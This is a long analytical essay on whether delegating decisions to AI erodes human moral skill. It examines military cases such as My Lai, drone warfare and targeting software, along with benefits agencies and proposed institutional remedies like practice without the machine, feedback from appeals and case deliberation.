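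Hovd concedes more than he seems to when he says recruits must learn to read the situation. A soldier may know that it is wrong to shoot civilians but fail to realise that the man digging beside a road at night is a farmer watering his crops. If soldiers learn to notice such things only on the job, they bring the right principles from ordinary life but only part of the skill.

### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

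Vallor and Hovd both admire Hugh Thompson, an American pilot. On 16 March 1968 US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet in Vietnam. The soldiers had expected to find enemy fighters but met no resistance. Thompson was supporting the operation in an observation helicopter. When he realised what was happening, he landed between a group of fleeing villagers and the advancing troops, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. His reports helped bring about an order to stop the killing.

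Vallor treats Thompson as a model of military virtue, according to Hovd. Hovd agrees with that view but doubts that Thompson learned his virtue mainly from war. Hovd draws on a biography by Trent Angers, which says Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them. He had been a Boy Scout and was active in the Episcopal church. Hovd asks whether it is impossible to imagine someone with this background supervising autonomous weapons well.

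Thompson's upbringing could have made the difference, but we can't assume it did. Anyone writing a hero's life will look for early signs of heroism, and plenty of the men who shot villagers must also have been Scouts or gone to church. To learn much from his childhood, we would have to compare it with theirs.

Thompson's experience of war does not explain the difference any better. He had arrived in Vietnam in December 1967, the same month as the infantry company that did most of the killing. It is unclear why three months of war would have taught him compassion but not them. The company had lost men to mines and booby traps in that time. Thompson also saw the massacre from above and did not answer to the officers directing it on the ground. His position that morning may explain as much as his upbringing or military experience.

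My Lai is also a poor test of moral skill, because nobody needs practice to see that shooting children in a ditch is wrong. Several soldiers on the ground refused to shoot, and many who did probably knew it was murder, so Thompson was more unusual for having the courage to threaten his own side than for seeing that the killing was wrong.

A better test would be a decision with no obvious answer. Suppose a commander can bomb a house where an enemy general is sheltering, but six civilians live there. Parents and neighbours never have to weigh six lives against a military advantage. Shepherd claims that a professor who is good with students would start almost from scratch on a battlefield, and this is much more believable for the commander's decision than for My Lai. Premise 5 therefore looks false for flagrant wrongs, which decent people can recognise anywhere, and more plausible for decisions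 with no civilian counterpart.

Researchers could test this by giving the same difficult cases to civilians, soldiers who have not seen combat, and veterans who have. If civilians judged as well as the veterans once someone had explained the military facts, Hovd would be largely right. None of the military ethics papers discussed here reports such a comparison, which would also face the usual problem that people disagree about the right answers.

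### An army that changes around its soldiers

Hovd doesn't conclude that autonomous weapons are harmless, because he thinks what counts as skill depends on the setting. In 1951 the NBA doubled the width of the lane in front of the basket to curb very tall players such as George Mikan. Mikan was as tall and practised as before, but the rule made his abilities less useful.

A new weapon can similarly change the skills an army's members need by changing how much the army can do. Hovd quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that autonomous weapons need no individual supervision, so an army can do a million times more killing by buying a million times more of them. They also weaken a political restraint on going to war, because a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own soldiers. An attack that is defensible once may be wrong as part of a campaign of thousands.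 The people who approve each attack may never see the whole campaign, or may have no way of thinking about it morally.

Hovd's example is the American use of drones against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that drones were not unlawful in themselves, and that the United States had attacked enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this argument considers the technology in the abstract and misses the scale of its use, including what it is like for civilians to live under armed drones. Each crew could judge its own strikes well even if nobody judged the campaign as a whole. He therefore thinks moral deskilling is more likely among military leaders than among ordinary operators.

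Hovd's account of how an institution can go wrong is convincing, but it rests on a single example and a good deal of interpretation. It is also unclear that the US military lost an ability it once had. American bombers killed far more civilians in the Second World War than drones have since, and it is hard to argue that the leaders of that period had a better sense of the moral importance of scale.

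Hovd also sees little harm in moving an army's moral knowledge from professionals' intuitions into the design of its equipment and its institutional structure, as long as the army doesn't lose that knowledge. But designs and procedures are general, like the laws Aristotle describes, so someone still has to recognise the cases they don't fit.

An unlawful order used to need the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. A commander with enough autonomous weapons no longer depends on them. Hovd doesn't draw out this consequence of the growth in what a few people can do, but he comes close when he discusses Thomas Aquinas. The medieval theologian regarded obedience in war as a virtue that requires judgment, so a soldier should consider whether an order serves the common good. In the die-roll experiments, people refused dishonest instructions far more often than machines did. An army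 that no longer needed soldiers' cooperation could lose the check their refusal provides, and so be deskilled as an institution, even if every remaining soldier judged as well as before.

The check has often failed. The soldiers who refused to shoot at My Lai did not stop the others. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, gives the example of American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked people because their behaviour resembled that of terrorists, without necessarily knowing who they were. Several people, some in different places, could watch the same video before a strike, and the crews still attacked weddings. Involving more people can give more chances for someone to object, but only if they see the problem and feel able to speak.

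### Virtue at a distance

Drone pilots leave the battlefield but still decide whether to attack, so they offer a partial test of Vallor's claim that soldiers learn virtue only in war. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2013 that pilots thousands of kilometres away have little use for courage, loyalty, honour or mercy. They face no physical danger, and he doubted that a screen could convey enough of a person's humanity for pilots to feel compassion. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, think he exaggerates. Soldiers often fear disgrace, or letting their comrades down, more than death, and a distant pilot can have those fears too. Rebera and Wood add that soldiers' virtues adapted to the crossbow, whose use a church council condemned in 1139, and to the weapons that followed.

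Their main evidence comes from Ukraine. In 2023 Ukrainian drones chased a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The drone crew suspected a trick and hesitated. After officers of their brigade conferred, the crew guided him to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took him prisoner. The pilot later said he still felt sorry for Anitin.

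Anitin's survival shows that mercy is possible at a distance, even through a screen. But it is one incident, which a newspaper reported because it was remarkable, and it can't show how often pilots behave this way. Rebera and Wood also point out that Ukrainian drone pilots work close to the front and are in almost constant danger, so this pilot may have learned a good deal from experiencing war first-hand. The case also doesn't address Vallor's greater concern, which is what happens when a machine makes the decision, because a person was flying the drone. The comparison with crossbows has the same weakness, since the archer still chose whom to shoot.

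Rebera and Wood also argue that soldiers who are safe and rested can deliberate better than soldiers under fire, so we should expect more of them. Vallor, by contrast, describes a supervisor who has a fraction of a second to object. Which view is right about a given job depends on whether the army uses its technology to give people more time or to fight faster.

Distance also doesn't seem to stop people from feeling responsible. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, argues that soldiers who work with autonomous weapons may become morally entangled with them and suffer lasting guilt over what the weapons do. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names, held funeral-like rituals for destroyed ones and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. Alexander also cites a study that found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of ordinary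 aircraft in rates of conditions such as depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and a review that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews.

Alexander calls his paper a "theoretical exploration", and the studies he cites measure distress rather than moral skill. People can feel terrible about a decision and make the same mistake next time. As an analogy, Alexander borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child and feels a regret that other people do not. The driver's regret is to his credit, but it gives him no practice in judgment, because he had no decision to make. The same could be true of a soldier whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person.

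### Habits that soldiers learn from machines

Work can teach people habits that undo the moral skill they bring from ordinary life, though most of this debate considers only whether work adds to that skill. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that this can happen with software that recommends targets or plans to commanders. Both teach at the US Army's staff college. They follow Aristotle in thinking that people form their characters by what they repeatedly do, and that includes deferring to a machine. A commander who accepts the software's recommendations every day is practising deference, even if they had a good moral upbringing.

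*Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021) describes a related danger, that people who work with military AI start to reason about ethics in terms of speed and optimisation. Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose using AI, and say a commander who ignored a useful tool would lack prudence. They use the war in Gaza to show how much software has sped up the choice of targets, but explicitly decline to say whether the software deskilled the leaders involved. They did not measure commanders' judgment, so their paper gives a reason to look for harmful habits but no evidence that commanders have them.

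Güneysu makes the bolder claim that early signs of moral deskilling are visible among Israeli soldiers in Gaza. The paper relies on press reports about Lavender, a system that produced lists of suspected militants. One source in the reports said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. Güneysu also mentions soldiers who mocked the dead, and one who filmed the demolition of buildings as a birthday present for his two-year-old daughter.

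If these reports are accurate, they describe serious wrongs, but they are weak evidence of lost moral skill. The army had given officers sweeping approval to use the lists, without requiring them to check why the system had chosen each person. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a decision may be deferring to the machine, obeying a policy or short of time. The soldiers who mocked the dead may have had nothing to do with Lavender. Nobody tested anyone's judgment before or after the system arrived. Güneysu acknowledges other causes, including harsh rules of engagement and the great inequality between the sides, and asks for more research on how much AI contributed to the dehumanisation of Palestinians.

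Güneysu explains soldiers' loss of restraint through three conditions that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified as making massacres easier: an authority approves the violence, the work becomes routine, and the killers stop seeing the victims as people. Güneysu argues that autonomous weapons could encourage all three, since soldiers may come to treat a successful machine as an authority. But all three can occur without machines, and they can stop people from using a moral ability they still have. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes ordinary life will protect soldiers from deskilling, because a good upbringing may leave soldiers knowing what is right without being enough to make them do it.

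Critics have called the idea of military deskilling speculative, and one suggests that soldiers who work with AI will become "differently skilled". Güneysu replies that deskilling is well documented in other occupations, so it is natural to expect it in the army. But most of that evidence concerns technical skill, not moral judgment.

### Trading technical skills for humanistic ones

Some writers hope that machines will leave soldiers with more time for ethics. Alexander quotes the defence writer Christian Brose, who believes intelligent machines could take over technical tasks and let more people than ever concentrate on the ethics of war. Wood and Rebera express a similar hope in their July 2026 paper, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which proposes the shift to humanistic skills mentioned earlier.

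They treat judgment as a limited resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest. By default, a commander should not use an AI system whose workings nobody can inspect. She should hand work to it only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making the decisions that matter. If she still has plenty left at the end of the day, she delegated too much. This rule would preserve a lot of practice, but it is hard to follow because nobody can measure how much judgment a commander has left, and exhausted people are often the last to notice it. A commander who finishes every day with almost none also has little left for an emergency.

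The hope also depends on armies spending the time they save on moral reflection, when they may prefer to use it to make more decisions. Ringquist and Thompson report that in 2025 the American goal was to select or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour.

Even if commanders did get the time, the new skills would not replace the old ones. The July 2026 paper emphasises self-reflection, honesty and the courage to admit one's limits, which people can learn in ordinary life as well as in the army. These would help a commander decide when to rely on a machine. But the paper also uses "naked soldier" cases to show what a targeting system can miss. In these cases, a soldier may hesitate to shoot an enemy who is a lawful target but happens to be bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A commander who leaves the choice of targets to such a system may become very good at knowing when to trust it, but she will get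 no practice at noticing circumstances like these.

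## Whether the loss matters if machines decide well

Suppose a better targeting system did detect that the soldier was bathing, and held fire in such cases more reliably than any commander. The commander would still get no practice at recognizing such cases. According to premise 6 of the deskilling argument, this is a loss even if the machine never shoots anyone it should have spared.

Imagining a machine that decides well helps separate the reasons for minding the loss of skill, even if no such machine ever exists. If the loss is bad only because machines make mistakes, better machines will solve the problem. Sparrow and Hatherley divide worries about deskilled doctors in this way. Some are pragmatic worries about what happens to patients when the technology fails, and these should fade as it improves. Others arise because using a skill can be valuable for its own sake, or as part of some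 other good, and a more reliable machine would not resolve them.

### Insurance against failure

Bainbridge warned that when a machine breaks down, the person who takes over may be out of practice. Lazar's team at the Australian National University applies her warning to moral decisions. They think people are good at extending what they know to new kinds of cases, but learn to do this on simple cases, which machines can easily take over.

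The value of keeping people in practice depends on how often the machine breaks down. Suppose an agency gets 1,000 exceptional claims a year. Practised officers get 20% of them wrong and the machine gets 5% wrong. The officers need to decide 100 of the claims to stay in practice, which causes 15 extra mistakes a year. If the machine were down for a year, practised officers would make 200 mistakes and officers out of practice would make 600, so practice would prevent 400. If the machine breaks down like this once every twenty years, practice prevents an average of 20 mistakes a year, more than the 15 it causes. If it breaks down once every forty years, practice prevents only 10 a year, and the agency would make fewer mistakes overall by letting its officers fall out of practice.

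These numbers are invented, and they leave out how bad each mistake is. Sparrow and Hatherley add that urgency and the alternatives matter too. A benefits office whose computer fails for a week can pay everyone provisionally and correct the errors later, but an army under attack can't wait for engineers to fix its computers.

Sparrow and Hatherley also warn that AI can make failures larger. Every hospital has a duty to its patients to use the best system available, so hospitals may all end up with the same one. An incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, while a fault in a shared system could affect hundreds of thousands. A machine with a lower error rate than any doctor could therefore be the bigger risk if its errors all come at once. A second system from another company would help, though they expect it to be expensive and sometimes unavailable.

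None of this gives anyone a reason to preserve skill if the machine really doesn't fail.

### Knowing whether the machine is right

A philosopher can assume that a machine decides well, but an agency has to check, and it has no test that can confirm a decision the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. If nobody at the agency could recognise exceptional cases, nobody there could tell whether the machine was handling them well or missing them. Even if the machine were perfect, the agency would need some skilled people until they had established that.

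They would also have to keep checking, because moral standards change. The Australian National University team argue that AI systems learn from past data and so reproduce past values, which means people must stay skilled enough to give them "moral upgrades". The Dutch officials, for example, gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew. A system trained on their decisions would have gone on giving girls less, and by the officials' standards it would have been deciding well. The argument is a little dated, since developers can now give a language model written principles and revise them without waiting for new decisions to train it on, but someone still has to judge whether the new principles are better.

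The person checking the machine need not be an official, however. The people who thought sewing was a reason to give girls less money had plenty of practice at deciding grants, and the change in attitudes to women came largely from outside their office. People can also recognise a good reason they would not have thought of themselves. Once a machine points to the letter about the burnt kitchen, almost anyone can see why it matters, so checking may require only ordinary moral competence. But if the machine overlooks the letter, the checker has nothing to react to.

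The need to judge machines is a reason to keep some people skilled, but not every officer. An agency with thousands of staff might need only a few dozen skilled people, if it could train their successors. It might also struggle to choose those successors. Rousse and Scapini (2026) observe in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that novices can now produce expert-level work with AI, so the quality of a junior officer's decisions may no longer show whether she could have made them alone.

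The Australian National University team describe another way people could lose the ability to judge a machine, even one that makes no mistakes. They imagine an AI that replaces a high court and issues rulings without giving reasons. Lawyers would then study how to predict its rulings instead of thinking about what justifies them, and would become worse at legal reasoning. This harm comes from the lack of reasons, so a machine that explained its rulings would do less damage. Language models readily give reasons, but these are not always the ones that produced the answer.

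### Whether claimants deserve a human decision

The same team suggest that respecting people may partly consist in using moral skill when deliberating about decisions that seriously affect their lives. Sparrow and Hatherley take a similar idea from Kant, that respecting people as autonomous requires us to be able to justify how we treat them with reasons they could accept or at least recognise as relevant. A machine whose reasoning nobody can follow arguably provides no such reasons, even when its decision is right.

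This argument still applies if the machine is reliable, because it concerns how someone reaches a decision, not which decision they reach. It also has an advantage over arguments about the character of officials, because the claimants themselves are supposed to gain, rather than bear a burden for somebody else's benefit.

But a claimant may not get an understanding official. He may get an officer with less than a minute for his file, or his result may depend on which official he gets, as it did for Colombians in the Miami immigration court. In either case, he might be treated with more respect if a machine decided his case and explained the decision in terms he could dispute.

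The explanation can also come from someone other than the decision-maker. Hovd, who sees little harm in an army moving moral knowledge from its members into its equipment and procedures, would presumably say the same of a benefits office. If the office acts well, it may not matter whether the knowledge is in an officer's head or in a computer. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives this view some support by holding that an organisation as a whole must explain its decisions. But it also warns of "ethics sinks", in which people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent and so fail to notice that nobody is responsible. To avoid this, the office needs people who can vouch for an explanation, and they can't honestly do that unless they understand the case.

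The man with £14,000 would probably choose the machine, which has a one in twenty chance of wrongly refusing his claim, over an officer who would listen to him but has a one in five chance of doing so. A parent at risk of losing a child might insist on being heard by a person, but would hardly accept a higher chance of losing the child by mistake in return. Both seem to want a hearing and an explanation, which an agency could offer while leaving the decision to the machine. The agency would still need staff who could listen well, which takes much of the same skill as deciding cases.

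The case for having a human decide looks stronger when the decision is about punishment. Many philosophers think that a criminal sentence expresses a community's condemnation as well as imposing a hardship, and it is hard to see how a machine could condemn anyone on a community's behalf.

### Skill as part of a good life

Vallor compares the loss of moral skill to the loss of crafts to argue that moral skill is valuable whatever it produces. She notes that people who buy handmade goods also value the object's connection to the skilled and knowledgeable person who made it.

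Most people would probably agree that losing a craft is sad, but they still buy factory-made shoes. Comparing moral judgment to a craft therefore gives a reason to regret its loss, but not much of a reason to give up the machine. The comparison is also limited because potters can keep their craft alive as a hobby without hurting anyone, while officials and soldiers practise moral judgment on other people's claims and lives.

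Societies have also given up many skills without much regret. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* mentions that gunpowder put archers and swordsmen out of work, and that the printing press did the same to scribes. Warnings about moral decline in particular have a poor record. Vallor herself recalls that in the 1920s people worried that the telephone would leave everyone isolated and ruin their capacity for moral interaction.

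*AI deskilling is a structural problem*, by the philosopher Avigail Ferdman (2025), distinguishes skills such as hunting, basket-weaving and coding from core human capacities. People may be able to give up the skills without harm, and often gain time to learn others. The core capacities are those for knowing things, creating, forming relationships and exercising willpower, and they include moral capacity and practical wisdom. Ferdman holds that a good human life consists partly in developing and using these capacities, so losing them is always bad, even if machines decide well. In an example she borrows, the value of standing on the summit of Everest comes from having climbed there, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses it.

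If Ferdman is right, a person whose machine made all her moral decisions perfectly would still have a worse life. This is plausible, but it is much less clear that an officer who can no longer spot exceptional benefit claims has lost a core capacity rather than a more ordinary skill, like basket-weaving.

This is a problem for the whole deskilling argument. Premise 5 requires that ordinary life can't supply the skill officials lose at work, which is most believable if the skill is specialised. But the more specialised the skill is, the less obvious it is that a good life needs it. If the skill is instead a general moral capacity, it matters a great deal, but officials can still exercise it with their children and neighbours.

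Ferdman's best reply is that the effects of automation accumulate. She is concerned about "capacity-hostile environments", in which machines take over writing, planning, navigation, entertainment and decisions all at once, and discourage people from finding other ways to use their capacities. She does not object to individual devices such as washing machines. Her main example is an AI personal assistant that suggests how to spend a free hour, resolve a conflict with a friend or find a career, until its user stops forming plans and only follows them. An officer who lived like this could not make up at home for the capacities no longer used at work. Ferdman's argument is philosophical, though, and she cites only tentative evidence that people are losing capacities in this way.

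Even if the skill is valuable in itself, preserving it may do too much harm to other people. In the invented agency, letting officers decide all 1,000 exceptional claims would cause 150 more mistakes a year than letting the machine decide them. It would be hard to justify a wrongful refusal to a claimant on the grounds that it was good for the officer's character. The Everest example doesn't answer this objection, because climbers mostly risk their own lives.

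Vallor grants that fewer civilian deaths would have to count in any moral assessment of autonomous weapons, but denies that only consequences matter. She tentatively prefers a policy of automating decisions only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate and leads to intolerable errors. She is therefore willing to give up some practice in moral judgment to prevent serious harm. This is compatible with Premise 6, which holds only that the loss is bad, not that it is worse than the alternative. But the premise then gives little reason to reject a machine that decides much better than people. It is most useful when the machine is only slightly better or the stakes are low.

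### Moral upskilling

People who hand some moral decisions to machines may have more time for harder ones. The Australian National University team imagine parents who become more involved with their children because a robot buys the groceries and cooks. They also expect new abilities to make new kinds of moral action possible. For example, helping the world's poorest people once meant moving to where they lived, but people can now do it from home.

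Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that doctors will get to keep the time AI saves. Demand for healthcare is almost unlimited, and it is much easier to count patients treated than to measure care, so hospitals are likely to use the time to treat more patients. That may be a good use, since those patients need doctors, but it wouldn't improve anyone's moral judgment.

Vallor's hopes for moral upskilling depend less on spare time. She suggests that AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield and also give soldiers feedback on how well their habits and patterns of decision fit the ideals of honour, courage and restraint. The idea is promising because lack of feedback is one of the main obstacles to learning moral judgment. Software might show a benefits officer that she makes exceptions for people who write good letters but seldom for people who write bad ones, a pattern she could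 hardly notice while reading one file at a time. Someone would still have to choose the standard, and a soldier or officer who only learned to get good ratings from the software would have gained no moral judgment.

Vallor (2017), in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, goes further and calls support for human moral and intellectual growth the "only acceptable use" of AI and automation. This seems too strong, since an AI that detects breast cancer is surely acceptable even if it makes nobody wiser. She also warns, more modestly, that although automation has historically led eventually to new areas in which people could develop expertise and wisdom, present technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern.

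### How moral AI could make cooperation rarer

A well-behaved machine could also change a society without affecting anyone's skill. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model pairs of strangers who meet once and each cooperate or defect. In their example, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

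Selfish people always defect. The rest are "conditional cooperators", who value mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they think there is at least a 50% chance that the other person will. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, the chance that a stranger will cooperate is at most 40%, so everyone defects and gets 1.

When people in the model act through an AI, each person can see which kind the other has chosen. One kind leaves its user free to defect, while the other, which Ao and Wu call "moral AI", can only cooperate. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with moral AI therefore knows it is safe to cooperate. Under these conditions, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt moral AI, and no selfish people do.

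Everyone does better on average, but selfish people gain most because they can exploit the users of moral AI. The equations give them an average payoff of 2.12, compared with 1.31 for conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher payoffs gradually becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% towards about 17%, where moral AI is no longer worth using. Everyone then defects again, and fewer people would like to cooperate than at the start.

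Changes to the model can weaken or strengthen this effect. If people can't always see which AI a stranger uses, the decline stops sooner. If they can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks moral AI, selfish people may adopt it too, and the two types then do equally well, though in other possible outcomes selfish people keep their advantage. If moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, more people find it worth using, and the decline can go further.

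Ao and Wu point out that each person's preferences stay the same while the mix of people changes, so the model doesn't directly support premise 6, which concerns lost skill. The model also has no data behind it, and it assumes one-off meetings between strangers. These suit exploiters unusually well, since people who deal with each other repeatedly can build up reputations. The decline also depends on how rigid the moral AI is, because it can't recognise exceptions and must cooperate even with someone who is likely to exploit it.

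## What institutions can do to preserve moral skill

An agency needs people who can check the machine and take over when it breaks down, so it has a reason to keep some of its staff in practice even if it sees no value in moral skill for its own sake. It could take several measures, which address different losses, but researchers have tested most of them only on technical skills or not at all.

### Regular practice without the machine

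In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often, for instance when the workload was low. It worried that pilots who always used the autopilot would be slower to recover an aircraft from trouble. Bainbridge had similarly suggested in 1983 that operators in industrial plants could take manual control for a short period in each shift, and that they should at least practise on a simulator if this was impossible.

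A benefits office could turn its computer off every Friday and have officers decide that day's claims from the files. This would mainly help experienced officers who are out of practice. Newcomers would also need a teacher. The office would process fewer claims on Fridays, and would make more mistakes if the computer was more accurate than its officers.

Aviation provides limited evidence for this measure. The FAA only recommended hand flying, and in 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was not well placed to know how often airline pilots did it. More hand flying also wouldn't have helped the pilots in Casner's simulator study, who struggled mainly with mental tasks such as navigation. Practice has to cover the part of the job that the machine has taken over. For a benefits officer, that probably includes reading the whole file, so a Friday spent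 deciding claims from computer-written summaries would do little good.

Ringquist and Thompson want the US Army to teach its officers to plan operations both with and without AI, because commanders may lose access to AI in the field and an enemy can probe the limits of a system more easily than those of each soldier. They also argue that AI multiplies whatever ability a soldier already has, so it makes a bad officer worse. That is too simple, because the AI assistant in the customer-support study helped the weakest workers most. The first two reasons are good, but neither shows how much unaided practice an officer needs.

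### Keeping some cases for people

Vallor would let machines take over only the types of decision where people make intolerable mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues would assign work partly according to who needs the practice. The software assigning tasks would sometimes give a person one that a machine could have done more efficiently, purely to maintain the person's skill. For junior staff, it would track what each one could do and choose tasks slightly beyond that. An AI might supply a template or do part of the task at first, then help less as the junior improved. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch an AI at work.

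Their proposal is one of the few that deal directly with failure to acquire a skill, but they have not tested it. The software would also need a measure of each junior's skill. That may be feasible for programmers, whose code either works or doesn't, but there is no agreed score for moral judgment. In a benefits office, an experienced colleague would probably have to choose the cases.

Exceptional claims are rare, so a random share of cases would give officers very little practice with them. The office could add old exceptional cases for which it had already settled the right answer, much as airport security software inserts images of guns into X-rays of real bags. But it shouldn't add too many, because an officer who finds an exceptional case in every tenth file may start to expect them.

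Reserving cases for people also seems unfair to the claimants who get a less accurate decision as a result. The office could avoid most of this harm by having a junior officer and the machine decide the same claims separately, with a senior officer settling any disagreement. Suppose the junior gets 20% of exceptional claims wrong, the machine gets 5% wrong, and the senior gets 10% of the disputed ones wrong. If the junior's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, then in every 100 claims both will be wrong on about 1 and they will disagree on about 23. The senior will get about 2 of the disputed claims wrong, bringing the total to about 3 wrong decisions, compared with 5 if the machine decided alone.

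The result is worse if the junior and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. If the junior gets every claim wrong that the machine gets wrong, 6 or 7 decisions in 100 will be wrong, slightly more than with the machine alone but far fewer than with the junior alone. Either way, the junior gets the practice and finds out about most of her mistakes. This takes more staff time, because the junior reads every file and the senior reads all the disputed ones.

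### Writing down an answer first

An officer could also decide each claim before the computer shows her its proposal. This preserves nearly all the practice, but the computer no longer saves her any time. To save time, the computer could instead hold back its proposal on only one file in ten until she had recorded her own answer. Her answers on those files would also provide a continuing test of how well she decides without help.

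A study of how people judge news suggests that this may not be enough. The MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes an experiment in which 67 people attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether some news items were real or fake, first alone and then again after discussing them with a chatbot. They then judged a new set alone. Talking to the chatbot improved their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but by the fourth week they did worse on the new items than they had at the start. Most of the decline came from failing to spot fake items.

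Everyone in the experiment answered before using the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people who went straight to the chatbot would have declined more. Some participants may also have grown tired of the task. Still, answering first did not protect them completely, possibly because their first answers didn't matter much, since they knew they would discuss the items and answer again. An officer who expects the computer to correct her could fill in her first answer just as carelessly. She would have more reason to take it seriously if a supervisor read some of these answers and discussed them with her.

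### Having to defend a decision

Dirk Lindebaum, a management professor, and three co-authors have a theory about when generative AI harms or improves managers' practical wisdom (University of Bath, *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, 2026). They think harm is most likely under intense time pressure, when managers use AI as a shortcut and stop asking questions or seeking other views. They think improvement is most likely when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. AI systems often explain their answers badly, so a manager who has to defend a decision must work out the missing reasons herself.

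For example, a manager might ask a chatbot whether to dismiss an employee whose work has got worse. If she is in a hurry, she might just take its advice. But if she has to explain the dismissal to the employee the next morning, she may notice that its advice didn't account for why the work got worse, and find out.

The theory is plausible, but Lindebaum and colleagues offer a model of the process without testing it experimentally. The theory also depends on AI explanations being poor. Current chatbots can write a fluent justification for almost anything, and a manager could submit that. She would find this harder if she had to defend the decision in person to someone who could ask follow-up questions.

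Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability makes people less deferential to machines. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people doing simulated flying tasks made fewer automation bias errors when they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy. *Brainrot* describes a survey of more than 300 knowledge workers, who said that fear of bad consequences, such as legal trouble, was their main reason for thinking critically when they used AI. Neither study measured moral judgment or showed that accountability preserves a skill over time.

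Accountability can also make officers too cautious. If they have to explain every exception but no refusals, refusing will always be easier. An office could correct for this by also asking officers to explain a random sample of refusals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that experts could add a "pre-mortem" to their decisions, in which they imagine that the decision has failed and work out why. An officer who had to imagine that refusing the man with £14,000 was a mistake might well go back to the man's file and find the letter.

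This measure works best against deference and shifted blame. It can also help an officer with some skill build on it, but she is unlikely to learn much from defending her decisions to a supervisor who can't recognise exceptional cases either.

### Learning from appeals and from the people affected

Officers could learn more from their mistakes if they heard about them. In 2012 British tribunal judges began giving the benefits department brief reasons when they overturned its decisions on a sickness benefit. The most common reason was that the claimant had given convincing evidence in person. An officer could learn from this to phone people before refusing them, but only if the reasons reach her and not just the department's statisticians.

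An office could send each overturned refusal back to the officer who made it, with the reasons. Appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, so the office would also need to check some of the claims that officers granted. It could also ask a few claimants, some months after the decision, what had happened to them. This feedback would help officers who never learned to judge well and those who have picked up a machine's mistakes. But appeals can take months, and contacting claimants would cost money. The feedback could also mislead officers if the appeal judges were inconsistent, as American immigration judges were.

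Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on using drone swarms in disasters, recommends that reviews record operators' reasons at the time as well as the outcome. A sensible decision can turn out badly, and an operator who hears only the result may learn the wrong lesson. Longo also recommends separating failures of competence, including those caused by overload, from deliberate violations and from reasonable disagreements about the rules. The asylum officers who disagreed about Indian claims might belong in the last group, in which case retraining them would be a mistake.

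Longo presents these recommendations as working hypotheses. The main danger is that managers will use the reviews to assign blame. Officers would then write down reasons that protect them, and nobody could learn much from reading them.

### Simulated and past cases

Simulations can give people experience of rare and dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Vallor doubts that simulations have enough moral weight to produce real virtue. She may be right about courage, because nothing bad happens to a trainee who makes an unpopular exception in an exercise. But an officer could plausibly learn to notice an important letter in a made-up case file, just as pilots learn in a simulator to recognise a failed instrument.

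Simulation and case discussion are the only measures that researchers have tested for an effect on anything close to moral judgment. Nursing students who interviewed people playing patients scored higher afterwards, as did students on Qi's ethics course. But both courses were short, and nobody tested whether the training preserves moral judgment in people who then work with a machine for years.

Many Dutch hospitals already hold "moral case deliberation", in which a trained facilitator helps staff discuss a real dilemma from their own ward. Evaluations have mostly relied on what participants said they got out of it. A benefits office could hold similar meetings about its own past cases. Real cases would have more moral weight than invented ones, particularly if some claimants were willing to come and describe how the decisions affected them.

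Discussing cases takes fairly little time, perhaps a few hours a month for each officer. It also passes on what experienced officers know before they retire, which could help prevent institutional deskilling. But participants already know that each case is worth discussing, so they get little practice at noticing such cases among ordinary files.

### Tools that point things out

Like the AI that Vallor suggests for soldiers, a tool for benefits officers could point out morally important facts. It might highlight the insurance payment in the man's bank statement without recommending anything. The officer would still have to work out why the payment mattered.

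This would preserve her practice at judging, but it could weaken her ability to notice things. The AI in the Polish colonoscopy study also just pointed things out, and doctors who were used to it did worse without it. Whatever the cause, that result is a reason not to assume a tool is harmless because it doesn't recommend a decision. The office could reduce the risk by having officers list the important facts themselves before seeing the tool's list.

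A tool could also ask questions. In the MIT Media Lab experiment, people did better on their own after conversations in which the chatbot asked focused questions or took them through the reasoning step by step, and worse after it just gave them the answer. This fits the Turkish mathematics trial, where hints did less harm than answers. But the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already thinking hard, in which case the questions might not be why they did better.

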